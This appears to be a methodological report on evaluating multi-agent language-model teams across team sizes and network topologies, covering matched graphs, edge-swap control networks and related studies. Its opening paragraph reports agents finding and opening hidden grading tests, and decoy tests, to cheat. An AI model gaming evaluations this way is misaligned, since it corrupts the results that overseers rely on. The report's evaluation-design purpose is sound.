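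The rerun was necessary because agents in the main experiment had found the hidden tests that graded their work and opened them in 234 runs. In one comparison there, teams without a coordinator succeeded 20 times out of 20, against 6 out of 10 for teams with one, but this difference disappeared once the researchers replaced the tests with decoys. At least one agent still opened the decoy test file in 80% of the 244 rerun attempts. If each agent had an independent 18% chance of opening the file, at least one would do so in about 80% of eight-agent teams and 55% of four-agent teams. All the reruns used eight agents, so they do not show whether agents in larger teams are more inclined to cheat.

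### One configuration, two curves

Destefanis and Aste collected their coordinator-free runs twice, with identical prompts, the same model version and overlapping dates. They summarised each size curve by an exponent a, where the number of messages grows as nᵃ for n agents. The two collections gave almost the same exponent on the four-step chain, 1.92 and 1.93, but gave 1.76 and 2.44 on the divided-specification task. Going from two agents to eight would multiply messages by about 11 with an exponent of 1.76 and by about 29 with an exponent of 2.44.

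The 95% confidence intervals, 1.57 to 1.96 and 2.32 to 2.57, do not overlap, so an estimate from either collection alone would have looked more precise than it was. The researchers ran 27 configurations of this task twice, and 13 of them differed significantly in message counts after correction for multiple comparisons. One of these averaged 31.4 messages per run one time and 2.0 the other. None of the 27 chain configurations differed significantly. Destefanis and Aste suggest that results vary more when a task leaves agents free to organise themselves.

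For the sixteen-step chain, they mixed the three team sizes within each day of data collection so that a change in the model service would not look like an effect of size. Evaluators would benefit from doing the same. They would also benefit from measuring the whole curve more than once, because the two collections disagreed even though their dates overlapped.

### An unconnected team at every size

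The curve for unconnected agents can take little compute to produce, because one pool of answers can supply teams of every size. Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, collected 25 independent answers to each question from each of six open models. They divided these into teams of 1, 2, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 and took each team's majority vote. But 25 answers make five separate teams of 5 and only one team of 15 or more, so the results for large teams are less certain.

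The "attacks" in this study are stray punctuation marks and misspellings in the maths questions. Despite the title, no agents are compromised. The table gives average accuracy across the six models and four sets of questions.

| Questions | 1 agent | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.8% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| Heavy punctuation noise | 65.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| Misspellings taken from Wikipedia | 60.6% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
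| Clean minus misspelled | 8.2 points | 8.6 points | 8.7 points |

Larger teams did better on every kind of question, but misspellings reduced their accuracy by just as much as they did for smaller teams. The published averages for 20 agents are less reliable because three of one model's entries exactly duplicate other models' figures. Alavi and colleagues suggest that misspellings push all copies of a model towards the same wrong answer, which a vote cannot correct, but they did not measure how correlated the errors were. The agents never communicate, so the result is about team size and voting, not networks.

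The study also reports an attack success rate, which is the fraction of a team's correct clean answers that become wrong after the change. On average, this rate varies little with team size. But larger teams answer more questions correctly when clean, so the rate covers a different set of questions at each size, probably with more hard ones for larger teams. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing one set of tasks in advance and scoring every team size on it.

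Bertalanič and Fortuna add connected curves to the unconnected one. They tested nine sizes from 1 to 30, with each agent answering a question and then revising its answer twice. Before revising, agents read everyone else's answers (debate), their own (self-correction) or answers to unrelated questions (noise). The answers before any revision serve as the unconnected team. One formula fits the variety of answers in all of these conditions:

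variety(n) = n / [1 + c(n − 1)n^(−β)]

The constant c reflects how similar the agents' answers are, and β reflects how quickly that similarity falls as the team grows. If β is 0, variety levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, variety keeps growing roughly as n^β/c. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to n. The next table shows the fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and the variety the formula gives for 5 and 30 agents.

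| Condition | c | β | 5 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected, no revision | 0.43 | 0.249 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.252 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Noise | 0.33 | 0.272 | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| Debate | 0.57 | 0.014 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The gap between debating and unconnected teams was 0.8 with five agents and 2.9 with thirty, so the effect of communication depends on team size. On multiple-choice questions, variety levelled off in every condition, including the unconnected one. Without that baseline, evaluators might have attributed the plateau to debate.

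Debate and self-correction improved accuracy by similar amounts, so less variety did not make the final vote much worse. But in teams of 30, all the agents agreed on a wrong answer to 26% of the maths problems after debate, compared with 3% after self-correction. This could matter for safety if a human overseer treats unanimity as a sign that an answer is reliable.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted the formula to teams of 2, 3 and 5 agents and used it to predict the results for teams of 7 to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but 27.4% for teams that mixed models. A small pilot can help an evaluator choose team sizes, but it can't replace running the larger teams. In the naming game, the Llama reversal begins at six agents, one more than the largest team in such a pilot.

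### Other wiring rules need their own curves

Under every wiring rule, changing the team size also changes some other property of the graph. The table shows these changes under three common rules when a team grows from 4 agents to 32.

| Wiring rule | What changes | What stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | Mean degree rises from 3 to 31 | Density (1), longest shortest path (1) |
| Ring | Longest shortest path rises from 2 to 16; density falls from 0.67 to 0.06 | Mean degree (2) |
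| Star | Hub's neighbours rise from 3 to 31; density falls from 0.50 to 0.06 | Longest shortest path (2), centralisation (1) |

If harm rises with team size in complete graphs, the cause could be the number of agents, n, or the number of colleagues each agent reads, which is always n − 1. Because the two numbers increase together, testing more team sizes cannot separate their effects. The evaluator also cannot assume that harm would rise with team size in a ring, where each agent always reads two colleagues.

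The debate experiments confirm that the wiring rule can change how variety grows with team size, since variety levelled off in complete graphs but not when each agent read a fixed number of peers. The size of the difference is less certain. The growth rate for nine peers comes from only two team sizes, 10 and 30, because the third team had three agents, too few for each to read nine peers. The growth exponents were also smaller on another measure, based on how often two agents agree. They were 0.17 with one peer and 0.09 with nine, compared with 0.39 and 0.25 on the first measure.

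Agents may also use the same permitted graph differently as the team grows. Destefanis and Aste allowed all agents to message one another at every size. They counted an agent's regular partners as those it sent at least two direct messages to, or received at least two from. In teams of eight, agents averaged 5.5 of 7 possible regular partners on the divided specification and 3.0 on the four-step chain. In teams of sixteen on the sixteen-step chain, they averaged 0.28 of 15, since most of the remaining messages were broadcasts.

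Flint and colleagues likewise studied only groups in which any agent can meet any other, though Passaro and colleagues have placed the same naming-game agents on other networks. To find out whether size has the same effect in sparse teams, an evaluator has to repeat the tests with the same sizes and tasks under a sparse wiring rule.

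## Choose graphs that differ in one property at a fixed team size

Two wiring rules may give different size curves, but an evaluator cannot tell from the curves alone which property of the graphs is responsible. To find out, the evaluator can keep the number of agents constant and compare graphs that match, as nearly as possible, in everything except one property. The familiar named graphs are poorly suited to this, as the figures for six agents show. Mean path length here is the length of the shortest path between two agents, averaged over all pairs.

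| Graph | Density | Centralisation | Mean path length | Longest shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Chain | 0.33 | 0.10 | 2.33 | 5 |
| Complete (mesh) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

A star connects six agents with five edges, all of them at one hub, while a mesh connects every pair directly and has no hub. If the star has a higher harm rate than the mesh, the cause could be its fewer edges, its longer paths or its hub, which relays every message between the other agents. The star and the chain both have five edges, so comparing them rules out density, but centralisation and path length still differ.

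### The complete list of small graphs

For small teams, the evaluator can choose from every possible graph. *Number of simple connected graphs on n unlabeled nodes*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 6 distinct connected graphs for four agents, 21 for five, 112 for six and 853 for seven. It includes short programs that generate them. The chain, star, ring and complete graph are four of the six graphs for four agents, but only four of the 112 for six agents. The other two four-agent graphs are a triangle with the fourth agent attached to one corner and a ring with one diagonal link.

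There are 11,117 connected graphs for eight agents and about 11.7 million for ten, so drawing a random sample is easier for larger teams. These counts assume two-way links and interchangeable agents. If six agents have six different roles, it matters which role goes where, and the number of connected graphs rises from 112 to 26,704.

Sorting the list by number of edges groups together graphs of equal density. Of the 112 graphs for six agents, 6 have five edges, 13 have six edges and 20 have nine. If the evaluator keeps everything outside the graph the same, any difference in harm within a group must come from how the edges are arranged.

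### Six trees with the same density

The six graphs with five edges are all trees, so exactly one route connects any two agents. They range from the chain to the star.

| Tree | Description | Centralisation | Mean path length | Longest shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Chain of six | 0.10 | 2.33 | 5 |
| T2 | Chain of five, with the sixth agent attached to the second | 0.40 | 2.13 | 4 |
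| T3 | Chain of five, with the sixth agent attached to the middle one | 0.40 | 2.07 | 4 |
| T4 | Two linked agents, each with two more attached | 0.40 | 1.93 | 3 |
| T5 | Hub with four neighbours, one of which has the sixth agent attached | 0.70 | 1.87 | 3 |
| T6 | Star | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2 |

Centralisation varies widely across these trees while density stays constant, but the more centralised trees also have shorter paths (the correlation between centralisation and mean path length is −0.95). If harm rose steadily from T1 to T6, the evaluator could not tell whether centralisation or path length was responsible.

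Some pairs from the middle of the table isolate one property better. Between T4 and T5, centralisation rises from 0.40 to 0.70, while mean path length changes by only 0.07 and the longest path stays at three steps. Between T2 and T4, centralisation stays at 0.40 while mean path length falls by 0.20. These differences are smaller than the one between a chain and a star, so their effects are probably smaller and need more runs to detect.

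With eight agents, an exact match is possible. If no two agents are more than two steps apart, every pair is at distance 1 (linked) or 2 (not linked), so

mean path length = 2 − density

Two such graphs with the same number of edges therefore have the same mean path length. For example, one graph is a ring of eight agents, with each agent also linked to the one opposite. The other has two unlinked hubs, each linked to the same six agents. Both graphs have 12 edges, a density of 0.43, a mean path length of 1.57 and no triangles (sets of three agents who are all linked). Centralisation is 0 in the ring and 0.57 in the graph with two hubs.

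### Two graphs that differ in triangles

Exactly two graphs connect six agents so that each has three neighbours. In the triangular prism, the agents form two triangles, and each agent is also linked to one agent in the other triangle. In K3,3, the agents form two groups of three, and each agent is linked to all three agents in the other group and none in its own.

The prism and K3,3 both have nine edges, a density of 0.60, a centralisation of 0 and a mean path length of 1.40, and no two agents are more than two steps apart in either graph. But the prism has two triangles and K3,3 has none, so the evaluator can use them to test whether an error is more likely to take hold when an agent's neighbours also read one another's output.

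Suppose one agent states a false claim, and every agent that reads a claim repeats it. In both graphs, three agents read the claim in the first round. Two of those three are linked in the prism, so each sees the other repeat the claim in the second round, whereas none of the three are linked in K3,3. In the same round, the two agents who have not yet seen the claim receive it from three neighbours in K3,3 and from two in the prism. K3,3 has no triangles, but it has nine loops of four agents, compared with three in the prism. A difference in harm between the two graphs would show that local arrangement matters, but it could come from the triangles or from the four-agent loops.

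### Rings with added links

To vary density while keeping centralisation at 0, the evaluator can start with a ring and add links in steps that give every agent the same number of new neighbours.

| Graph for six agents | Edges | Density | Mean path length | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 6 | 0.40 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Ring plus links between opposite agents | 9 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Ring plus links between agents two places apart | 12 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 8 |
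| Complete | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20 |

Adding a single link would give two agents an extra neighbour and raise centralisation from 0 to 0.20. Linking all three pairs of opposite agents at once keeps centralisation at 0 and produces K3,3. The evaluator can also run the prism, which has the same density but contains triangles, to see how much triangles matter at that step.

Each new link in this series shortens the average path between agents, because it directly connects two that were at least two steps apart and lengthens no other path. The measured effect of density therefore includes the effect of shorter paths.

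Passaro and colleagues ran a much larger series of this kind in their naming-game simulations. They kept the population at 10,000 agents and connected them at random, giving every agent in a graph the same number of neighbours. With four neighbours, agents based on QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as in a complete graph, depending on the word pair. With 16 neighbours they took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. Most of the speedup came well before the graph was complete. GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same trend, but Llama agents with few neighbours could agree faster or slower than in a complete graph.

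Connectivity can also change which option a population settles on. On a complete graph, at least 99.5% of GPT-4o populations choosing between "tall" and "short" settled on "tall". When each agent had only four neighbours, 94.5% to 100% settled on "short". Team size and centralisation were the same in both conditions, so the reversal must come from having fewer neighbours or from something that changes with it, such as longer paths.

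Comparing this four-neighbour network with the one with hubs is less effective at isolating the effect of hubs, because the network with hubs also has more than twice as many links. Its mean degree is 8.64, compared with 4.00 for the four-neighbour network.

### Equal numbers of neighbours in human groups

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, used a matched design to study human groups. In 256 web-based experiments, groups of 16 people worked on a complex problem and shared information through one of eight networks. Everyone had three neighbours in every network, so each network had 24 edges, a density of 0.20 and a centralisation of 0.

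Each of the eight graphs was chosen for an extreme value of one property, such as the highest average clustering (links among an agent's neighbours) or the lowest average betweenness (how often an agent lies on the shortest paths between others). *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) describes how to find such graphs. A program repeatedly swaps links without changing any agent's number of neighbours, and keeps only the swaps that move the chosen property in the desired direction.

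*Individual vs. Group Success in Social Networks* (Mason, 2011) describes a game of this design. Players searched a hidden landscape of payoffs with one best point. Each player could see where three others had searched and what they had earned, and could copy them. Players did not know they were part of a larger network. Because everyone had three neighbours, each player saw the same amount of information in every network, and only the route by which it had reached the neighbours differed.

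Mason and Watts found that groups did better on networks that spread information quickly. This was surprising because earlier work had suggested that slow networks help with hard problems by giving people more time to explore before they all copy the same solution.

Barkoczi and Galesic offer an explanation based on simulations of 100 agents on the same eight types of graph, plus a complete graph and a lattice. On complex problems, slow networks did better when agents copied the most successful of three contacts, while fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among three contacts. The participants in Mason and Watts's experiment were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, which fits the second case.

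Brackbill and Centola (2020) used a less closely matched design than Mason and Watts and got the opposite result in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*. In eight trials, statistically trained volunteers tried to find the best model for a dataset. Each trial compared two groups of equal size, either 10 or 20 people. One group was fully connected, while in the other each person saw the work of four neighbours in a ring-like lattice. The lattice group found better solutions in every trial.

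Brackbill and Centola emphasise path length, which earlier theory had identified as the most important property for such problems. But their networks also differed in degree and density: in groups of 20, each person had 19 neighbours in the complete network and 4 in the lattice. The experiment is good evidence that the complete network did worse, but it can't separate the effect of short paths from that of seeing more people's solutions. A closer comparison would keep everyone at four neighbours and rearrange the links to shorten the paths. For 20 people, this could reduce mean path length from 2.89 in the lattice to no less than 1.95, compared with 1.00 in the complete network.

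Results from even a perfectly matched comparison may not carry over to agents that make decisions differently. Earlier simulations had suggested that a highly clustered network would help players reach the best joint outcome in a coordination game. *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) found that human players did no better on such a network than on a random one. The simulations matched the human results only after the researchers gave the simulated players the decision rule that people had used. An evaluator should therefore test language-model agents directly rather than borrow a ranking of networks from human experiments.

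### Sixteen language-model agents on the same eight graphs

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, did this with the eight graphs from Mason and Watts. Their 16 agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and played the naming game for the same points as in Flint and colleagues' study, but they chose from ten letters and played only with agents they shared an edge with. Each round paired the two agents on one randomly picked edge. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. Each of the 24 combinations of graph and memory length had 18 runs of 1,600 rounds, for a total of 432 runs.

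The researchers compare four "decentralised" graphs with four "centralised" ones. These labels use a different sense of centralisation from the one defined earlier, which is 0 in all eight graphs because every agent has three neighbours. The "decentralised" graphs have shorter paths and less clustering, so this report calls them short-path graphs and the others long-path graphs. A run counts as settled once the number of letters in use never again exceeds its final average by more than 0.5.

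| | Memory of 2 | Memory of 5 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching choices at the end, short-path graphs | 99.6% | 91.5% | 85.2% |
| Matching choices at the end, long-path graphs | 94.2% | 90.6% | 89.1% |
| Rounds until settled, short-path graphs | 419 | 482 | 615 |
| Rounds until settled, long-path graphs | 926 | 284 | 190 |

Agents matched more often on short-path graphs when they had a memory of two, but more often on long-path graphs when they had a memory of ten. An evaluator who tested only one memory length would have missed this reversal. Memory length is easy to overlook because it is often a default setting in the software.

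Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that longer memory slows settling on short-path graphs and speeds it up on long-path graphs, but the slowdown depends on the tolerance used to measure settling time. In one of their recalculations, which lets a run exceed its final average by one letter instead of half a letter, the times on short-path graphs are 303, 210 and 322 rounds. The slowdown almost disappears, and a memory of five is fastest. On long-path graphs, the time still falls sharply, from 424 rounds to 70.

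More letters survived on long-path graphs at every memory length. Agents there could match their neighbours about nine times out of ten while different parts of the network used different letters. Measuring only whether pairs agree would hide this division. The division is harmless here because any letter is as good as another, but a safety evaluation of a team that must follow one shared rule could miss a similar division in the same way.

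The matched design rules out team size, density and number of neighbours as explanations for the difference between the two groups of graphs, but the groups differ in more than path length. The short-path graphs have average clustering of 0 to 0.25 and average betweenness of 0.09 to 0.12, while the longer-path graphs have 0.37 to 0.50 and 0.16 to 0.20. The ranges do not overlap on either property, so path length, clustering or betweenness could explain the result, alone or together.

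The significance tests also treat each run as an independent observation, although each graph was used in 54 runs. The 432 runs give precise results for these eight graphs, but a general claim about long-path networks is based on only four graphs of each kind.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compare agents within the same graph, so differences between graphs can't explain the patterns they find. In all eight graphs, agents with higher betweenness matched their partners less often than other agents did. In all six graphs where clustering varied, agents with more clustered neighbourhoods matched more often. But an agent that connects separate groups usually has neighbours that are not linked to one another, so the two findings may partly describe the same agents.

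To check whether the results were specific to Gemini, the researchers showed 240 of the agents' histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter in 95.4% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 94.2%. This suggests that several models share the decision rule, although the researchers did not rerun the full games with the other two.

### Choosing graphs with weakly correlated properties

Across the eight graphs, clustering has a correlation of −0.93 with closeness, a measure that is higher when paths are shorter. *Local rewiring algorithms to increase clustering and grow a small world* (2016) explains why one tends to fall as the other rises. Short paths across a network need links between distant groups, but agents in different groups rarely have neighbours in common, so these links seldom form triangles.

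The conflict is easy to see when every agent has three neighbours. Each neighbour has two further links, so an agent can reach up to six more agents in two steps. If two of the neighbours are linked to each other, that uses one of the two further links each has, so the agent can reach at most four more.

A correlation between two properties makes it harder to estimate their separate effects. In a regression that includes both, a correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimate by

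1 / (1 − r²)

compared with uncorrelated properties that have the same spread. This is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, about 7 for the eight graphs and about 10 for the six trees. At a correlation of 1 or −1 the formula has no finite value, which is aliasing.

Properties can be less correlated in a smaller selection of graphs. Two of the long-path graphs have the same average closeness (0.31) and the same longest path (six steps), but their average clustering is 0.50 and 0.37, so comparing them is a reasonable test of clustering. Across all four long-path graphs, the correlation between clustering and closeness is only 0.28. But their closeness ranges only from 0.27 to 0.31, compared with 0.27 to 0.45 across all eight graphs, so an effect of path length would be hard to detect.

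An evaluator can make the choice systematically:

1. List all the connected graphs of the chosen size, or a large random sample.
2. Calculate density, centralisation, mean path length and clustering for each, plus any other property likely to affect the result.
3. Decide how many graphs to test and how wide a range each property of interest must cover.
4. Among the sets that meet these requirements, choose the one whose strongest correlation is weakest.

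With six agents there are about 6.2 million ways to choose four of the 112 graphs, so a computer can check them all. Sometimes it is more useful to make one correlation exactly zero and accept others. In the following four graphs, the correlation between density and centralisation is exactly zero.

| Graph for six agents | Density | Centralisation | Mean path length | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
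| Ring | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.80 | 0 |
| Hub with four neighbours, two of them linked; the sixth agent attached to one of the other two | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1 |
| Triangular prism | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.40 | 2 |
| Hub linked to all five others, which also form a chain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.40 | 4 |

The four graphs cover every combination of the two densities and two centralisations, so an evaluator can estimate the effect of each property and their interaction. Centralisation also has no correlation with mean path length, which solves the problem with the six trees. But density and mean path length have a correlation of −1. Adding a fifth graph, in which a tail of two agents is attached to four fully connected agents, weakens this only to −0.96, so the two properties are very hard to separate in teams this small.

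The number of triangles correlates with density at 0.85 and with centralisation at 0.51. Replacing the prism with K3,3 lowers the correlation with density to 0.46 but raises the correlation with centralisation to 0.76, so the better choice depends on whether the effect of density or of centralisation matters more to the evaluator.

Evaluators should publish a table like this one with their results, along with the correlation between every pair of properties, including those they did not set out to study. They should word their findings to reflect these correlations. With the four graphs above, an evaluator could report an effect of "higher density and the shorter paths that came with it", but not of density alone. An evaluator reporting an effect of centralisation would need to note that the graphs with hubs also had more triangles.

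## Compare against randomised control networks

An evaluator can pick matched graphs from a complete list only when the team is small. For a team of 40, or a communication graph copied from a real product, it is easier to build comparison graphs by randomising the one under test. A control network keeps chosen properties of the tested graph, such as its number of links, and scrambles the rest. If agents do more harm on the original than on its controls, the difference must come from the scrambled properties.

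### Graph measures shift with size and density

The values that clustering, path length and centralisation can take depend on a network's size and density, so comparing them directly between two networks can mislead. For example, if every agent has three neighbours, mean path length cannot be lower than 3.15 with 40 agents or 6.14 with 400, however the links are arranged.

The clustering expected by chance also changes with team size. Foster, Foster and colleagues (2009), in *Clustering Phase Transitions and Hysteresis*, find that a large random network in which everyone has k neighbours contains about (k − 1)³/6 triangles, whatever its size. If each agent has three neighbours, that is about 1.3 triangles, and the chance that two neighbours of an agent are linked is about 1.3/n, where n is the number of agents. A clustering value of 0.03 is therefore close to chance for 40 agents but about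 ten times the chance level for 400.

Adding one link to a ring raises centralisation from 0 to 1/(n − 1), which is 0.20 for six agents and 0.03 for forty. Density also sets a ceiling:

highest possible centralisation = (1 − density) × n/(n − 2)

An eight-agent graph with three-quarters of its possible links cannot exceed 0.33, even if one agent is linked to everyone.

Anderson, Butts and Carley described this problem in 1999 and attributed it to "fundamental constraints on the space of graphs". Faust (2006), in *Comparing Social Networks*, quotes their conclusion and gives an example in which ties can run one way. The chance that three people all have ties to each other in both directions is density to the sixth power. If everyone has three ties, that chance is 0.0014 in a group of 10 and less than one in a billion in a group of 100. Faust also compared how often each pattern of ties among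 three members occurred in 51 social networks of people, monkeys, cows and other animals. Density and other properties of individuals and pairs accounted for about two-thirds of the similarity between networks.

Dividing each measure by its value in a random network does not reliably solve the problem. In a ring lattice, where each node is linked to its nearest few on either side, clustering stays the same as the network grows, while clustering in random networks falls. The ratio therefore rises with size even though the lattice's structure has not changed.

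Van Wijk and colleagues show how large such shifts can be. They compared two maps of the same five people's brains, one dividing the cortex into 998 regions and the other into 66. A common index that divides relative clustering by relative path length was 7.84 for the first map and 1.84 for the second. They then tried a method from Anderson and others, which simulates networks of both sizes from one model to find how large a difference size and degree alone would produce. They concluded that these two factors could not fully explain the observed difference. But the model needed different settings to fit each map, so it was unclear which version should be the baseline.

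It is safer to compare harm rates directly, by running the same agents on the tested graph and on controls of the same size.

### What each control keeps

A randomised control can keep only the original network's basic counts or much more of its structure. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (Therianos, 2026) orders controls for a fruit-fly larva's nervous system by how much they keep, and states which claim each one can support. The table adapts this ordering to agents and adds a control that Passaro and colleagues used.

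| Control | What stays the same | What could explain a difference in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Random links | Team size and number of links | Unequal numbers of neighbours, or the arrangement of links |
| Swapped links | Also each agent's number of neighbours | The arrangement of links, such as clustering, path length or separate groups |
| Swapped links within roles | Also the number of links between each pair of roles | The arrangement of links within and between roles |
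| Reshuffled partners | Each agent's number of neighbours, but with new neighbours each time | Having lasting partners, or the arrangement of links |

The first control places the required number of links at random among all possible pairs of agents. If the original network has a hub and these controls do not, the hub alone could explain a higher harm rate in the original. The second control removes that explanation because its hub has the same number of links as the original hub, but to different agents.

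Network scientists call the last control an annealed network. If the team works in rounds, the evaluator can draw a new graph before each round. This also changes how many different agents each agent hears from. Over ten rounds, an agent with three neighbours hears from three others on a fixed graph, and from as many as 30 if the graph is redrawn each round.

### The edge-swap algorithm

The standard way to scramble links while keeping every agent's number of neighbours is to swap the ends of two links. Foster and colleagues describe the procedure for two-way links:

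1. Pick two links at random that have no agent in common, such as A–B and C–D.
2. Choose at random between the two ways of reconnecting the four agents, A–C with B–D or A–D with B–C.
3. If either new link already exists, reject the swap and keep the current graph. Otherwise, replace the old links with the new ones.
4. Count the attempt whether or not it succeeded, and return to step 1.
5. After many attempts, save the graph as one control.

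Each agent in a swap loses one link and gains one, so no degree changes. If the program runs long enough, every graph with the same degrees is equally likely.

That holds only if rejected swaps count as steps. Six labelled agents with three neighbours each can form 70 graphs, of which 60 are triangular prisms and 10 are K3,3. A correct sampler therefore produces K3,3 in 14% of draws. But K3,3 allows 18 successful swaps and a prism only 12, so a program that counts only successful swaps produces K3,3 in 20% of draws.

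An evaluator can also easily stop randomising too early. Foster and colleagues knew of no exact results on how many attempts are enough, although experience suggested that the method works quickly. An evaluator can track clustering and the share of original links still in place, and continue until both level off. This takes a computer very little time for a team of agents.

Swaps can split a graph into separate pieces. Since an error in one piece cannot reach the others, the evaluator should discard such graphs at the end and draw replacements.

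One-way links need a different swap, in which A→B and C→D become A→D and C→B. This swap alone cannot reach every graph that keeps each agent's numbers of incoming and outgoing links unchanged. For example, it cannot reverse the three-agent loop A→B→C→A. Swapping A→B and B→C would give A→C and a link from B to itself, which is not allowed, and the other pairs fail in the same way. Adding a second move that reverses such loops fixes this.

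Keeping more properties can trap the program near its starting point. Foster and colleagues tried to control the number of triangles as well as the degrees. In networks where everyone had three neighbours, the result depended on the starting point with 200 or more nodes, but not with 100 or fewer. In networks with unequal degrees, tightly linked groups could survive extremely long runs. A control meant to match both degree and clustering may therefore retain much of the structure it should scramble.

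One control graph may be unusual by chance, so the evaluator needs several. With 19 controls, an original that is no different from them has a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest harm rate.

### Four common graphs with no degree-preserving control

For the chain, ring, star and complete graph, there is nothing for the edge-swap algorithm to find. Each is the only connected graph with its degrees:

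- **Complete graph.** Every agent has n − 1 neighbours, so it must be linked to everyone else.
- **Star.** One agent has n − 1 neighbours and is linked to everyone. This uses up the only link that each of the others has.
- **Ring.** Every agent has two neighbours. A walk that enters an agent by one link can always leave by the other, so it ends only when it returns to its start. No agent on this loop has a spare link, so in a connected graph the loop contains the whole team.
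- **Chain.** Two agents have one neighbour and the rest have two. A walk from one of the two cannot return to an agent it has already passed, because that agent has no unused link. It must end at the other agent with one neighbour. Again, no agent on the route has a spare link, so the route contains the whole team.

In a star, all links share the hub, so step 1 never finds two separate links. In a complete graph, every replacement link already exists. Swaps can succeed in a ring or chain, but they produce either the same shape with the agents reordered or a disconnected graph, such as two rings of three agents.

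Degree-preserving controls therefore do not exist for the graphs that most agent studies use. If a star has a higher harm rate than a chain, no such control can show whether the difference depends on anything more than one agent having n − 1 neighbours and the others having one each. The evaluator can still compare the star with other graphs that have the same number of links, such as the six trees described earlier. For a ring of identical agents, reshuffling their order before each round tests whether keeping the same neighbours matters.

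With four agents, no two of the six connected graphs have the same degrees, so none has a control. The smallest graphs with a control have five agents. For example, a square with a fifth agent attached and a triangle with a tail of two agents both have agents with 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 neighbours. With six agents, trees T2 and T3 can serve as controls for each other, as can the prism and K3,3.

### Brain wiring and its controls

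Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they ask whether a brain's wiring diagram, or connectome, makes a better computing network than random wiring. Three studies from 2026 show how much the answer depends on the choice of control network.

Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a network with the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system to recognise the direction of a moving edge. The network had 45,669 nodes and about 1.5 million links. After five training steps, its error was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a network with random links, and it was also much less active. But both networks started from parameters already trained on the real wiring. The table shows how the gaps in error and activity changed as Dhiman improved the comparison.

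| Starting parameters | Control network | Control's extra error | Control's extra activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the real wiring | Random links | 0.184 | 1.206 |
| Random | Random links | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Random | Swapped links | 0.000 | −0.011 |

Giving both networks a fair start eliminated the advantage in error and 97% of the gap in activity. The degree-preserving control removed only the remaining activity gap. The equivalent mistake in an agent study would be to tune prompts on a star network and then use them to compare the star with a mesh.

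The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Dhiman made 250,000 swaps in each control, and a swap replaces two links, so at least two-thirds of the original links remained. That overlap may be why the swapped networks performed like the original. This does not affect the result for error, since the real wiring's advantage there had already disappeared in the comparison with fully random links. All the comparisons come from the first ten training steps, so they do not show how the networks compare after full training.

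In Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues' *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), human brain wiring kept part of its advantage. The researchers left each brain network fixed and trained only a simple readout of its activity. In 200 adult brain networks, the real wiring scored on average 0.98 standard deviations better than degree-preserving controls. However, these controls had also reassigned the strengths of the connections. The researchers separated the two changes by shuffling the strengths on the original wiring:

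original − control = (original wiring with shuffled strengths − control) + (original − original wiring with shuffled strengths)

The first bracket, the effect of the wiring, was 0.70. The second, the effect of how the strengths were placed, was 0.28. Under two other rules for reassigning strengths, their placement explained 56% and 75% of the advantage. An artificial network matched in size, number of links and strengths did at least as well as the brain networks, so the remaining advantage was not unique to brains.

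Links between agents can also have attributes, such as a message limit or a trust score. If a control moves these attributes along with the links, the evaluator should also shuffle the attributes alone on the original graph.

In Therianos's simulation of the fruit-fly larva's nervous system, the overall strength of the response was almost the same in 1,000 rewired versions that kept each neuron's degrees and total outgoing strength. But when only a few neurons received input, activity stayed within a fifth of the network with the real wiring and spread to two-thirds of it in the rewired versions. The difference persisted when the rewiring also kept the number of links between each pair of cell types. An agent study that records only the team's overall harm rate could miss a similar effect of wiring on which agents an error reaches.

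### Up to 100,000 agents on four networks

Passaro and colleagues applied controls of this kind to language-model agents. They used the naming-game agents from Flint and colleagues' study, in populations of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They ran each combination of model, word pair, network and size 1,000 times, or 300 times at the largest size. The table describes the four networks at 10,000 agents.

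| Network | Mean degree | Spread of degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4.00 | Every agent has four neighbours |
| Nearly uniform | 4.76 | 84% of agents have four or five |
| With hubs | 8.64 | Half have four or five; 2.5% have 36 to 100 |
| Complete | 9,999 | Every agent is a neighbour of every other |

The researchers set the degrees in the first three networks, then linked the agents at random. These networks are therefore much like the output of the edge-swap algorithm, with no deliberate clustering or separate groups.

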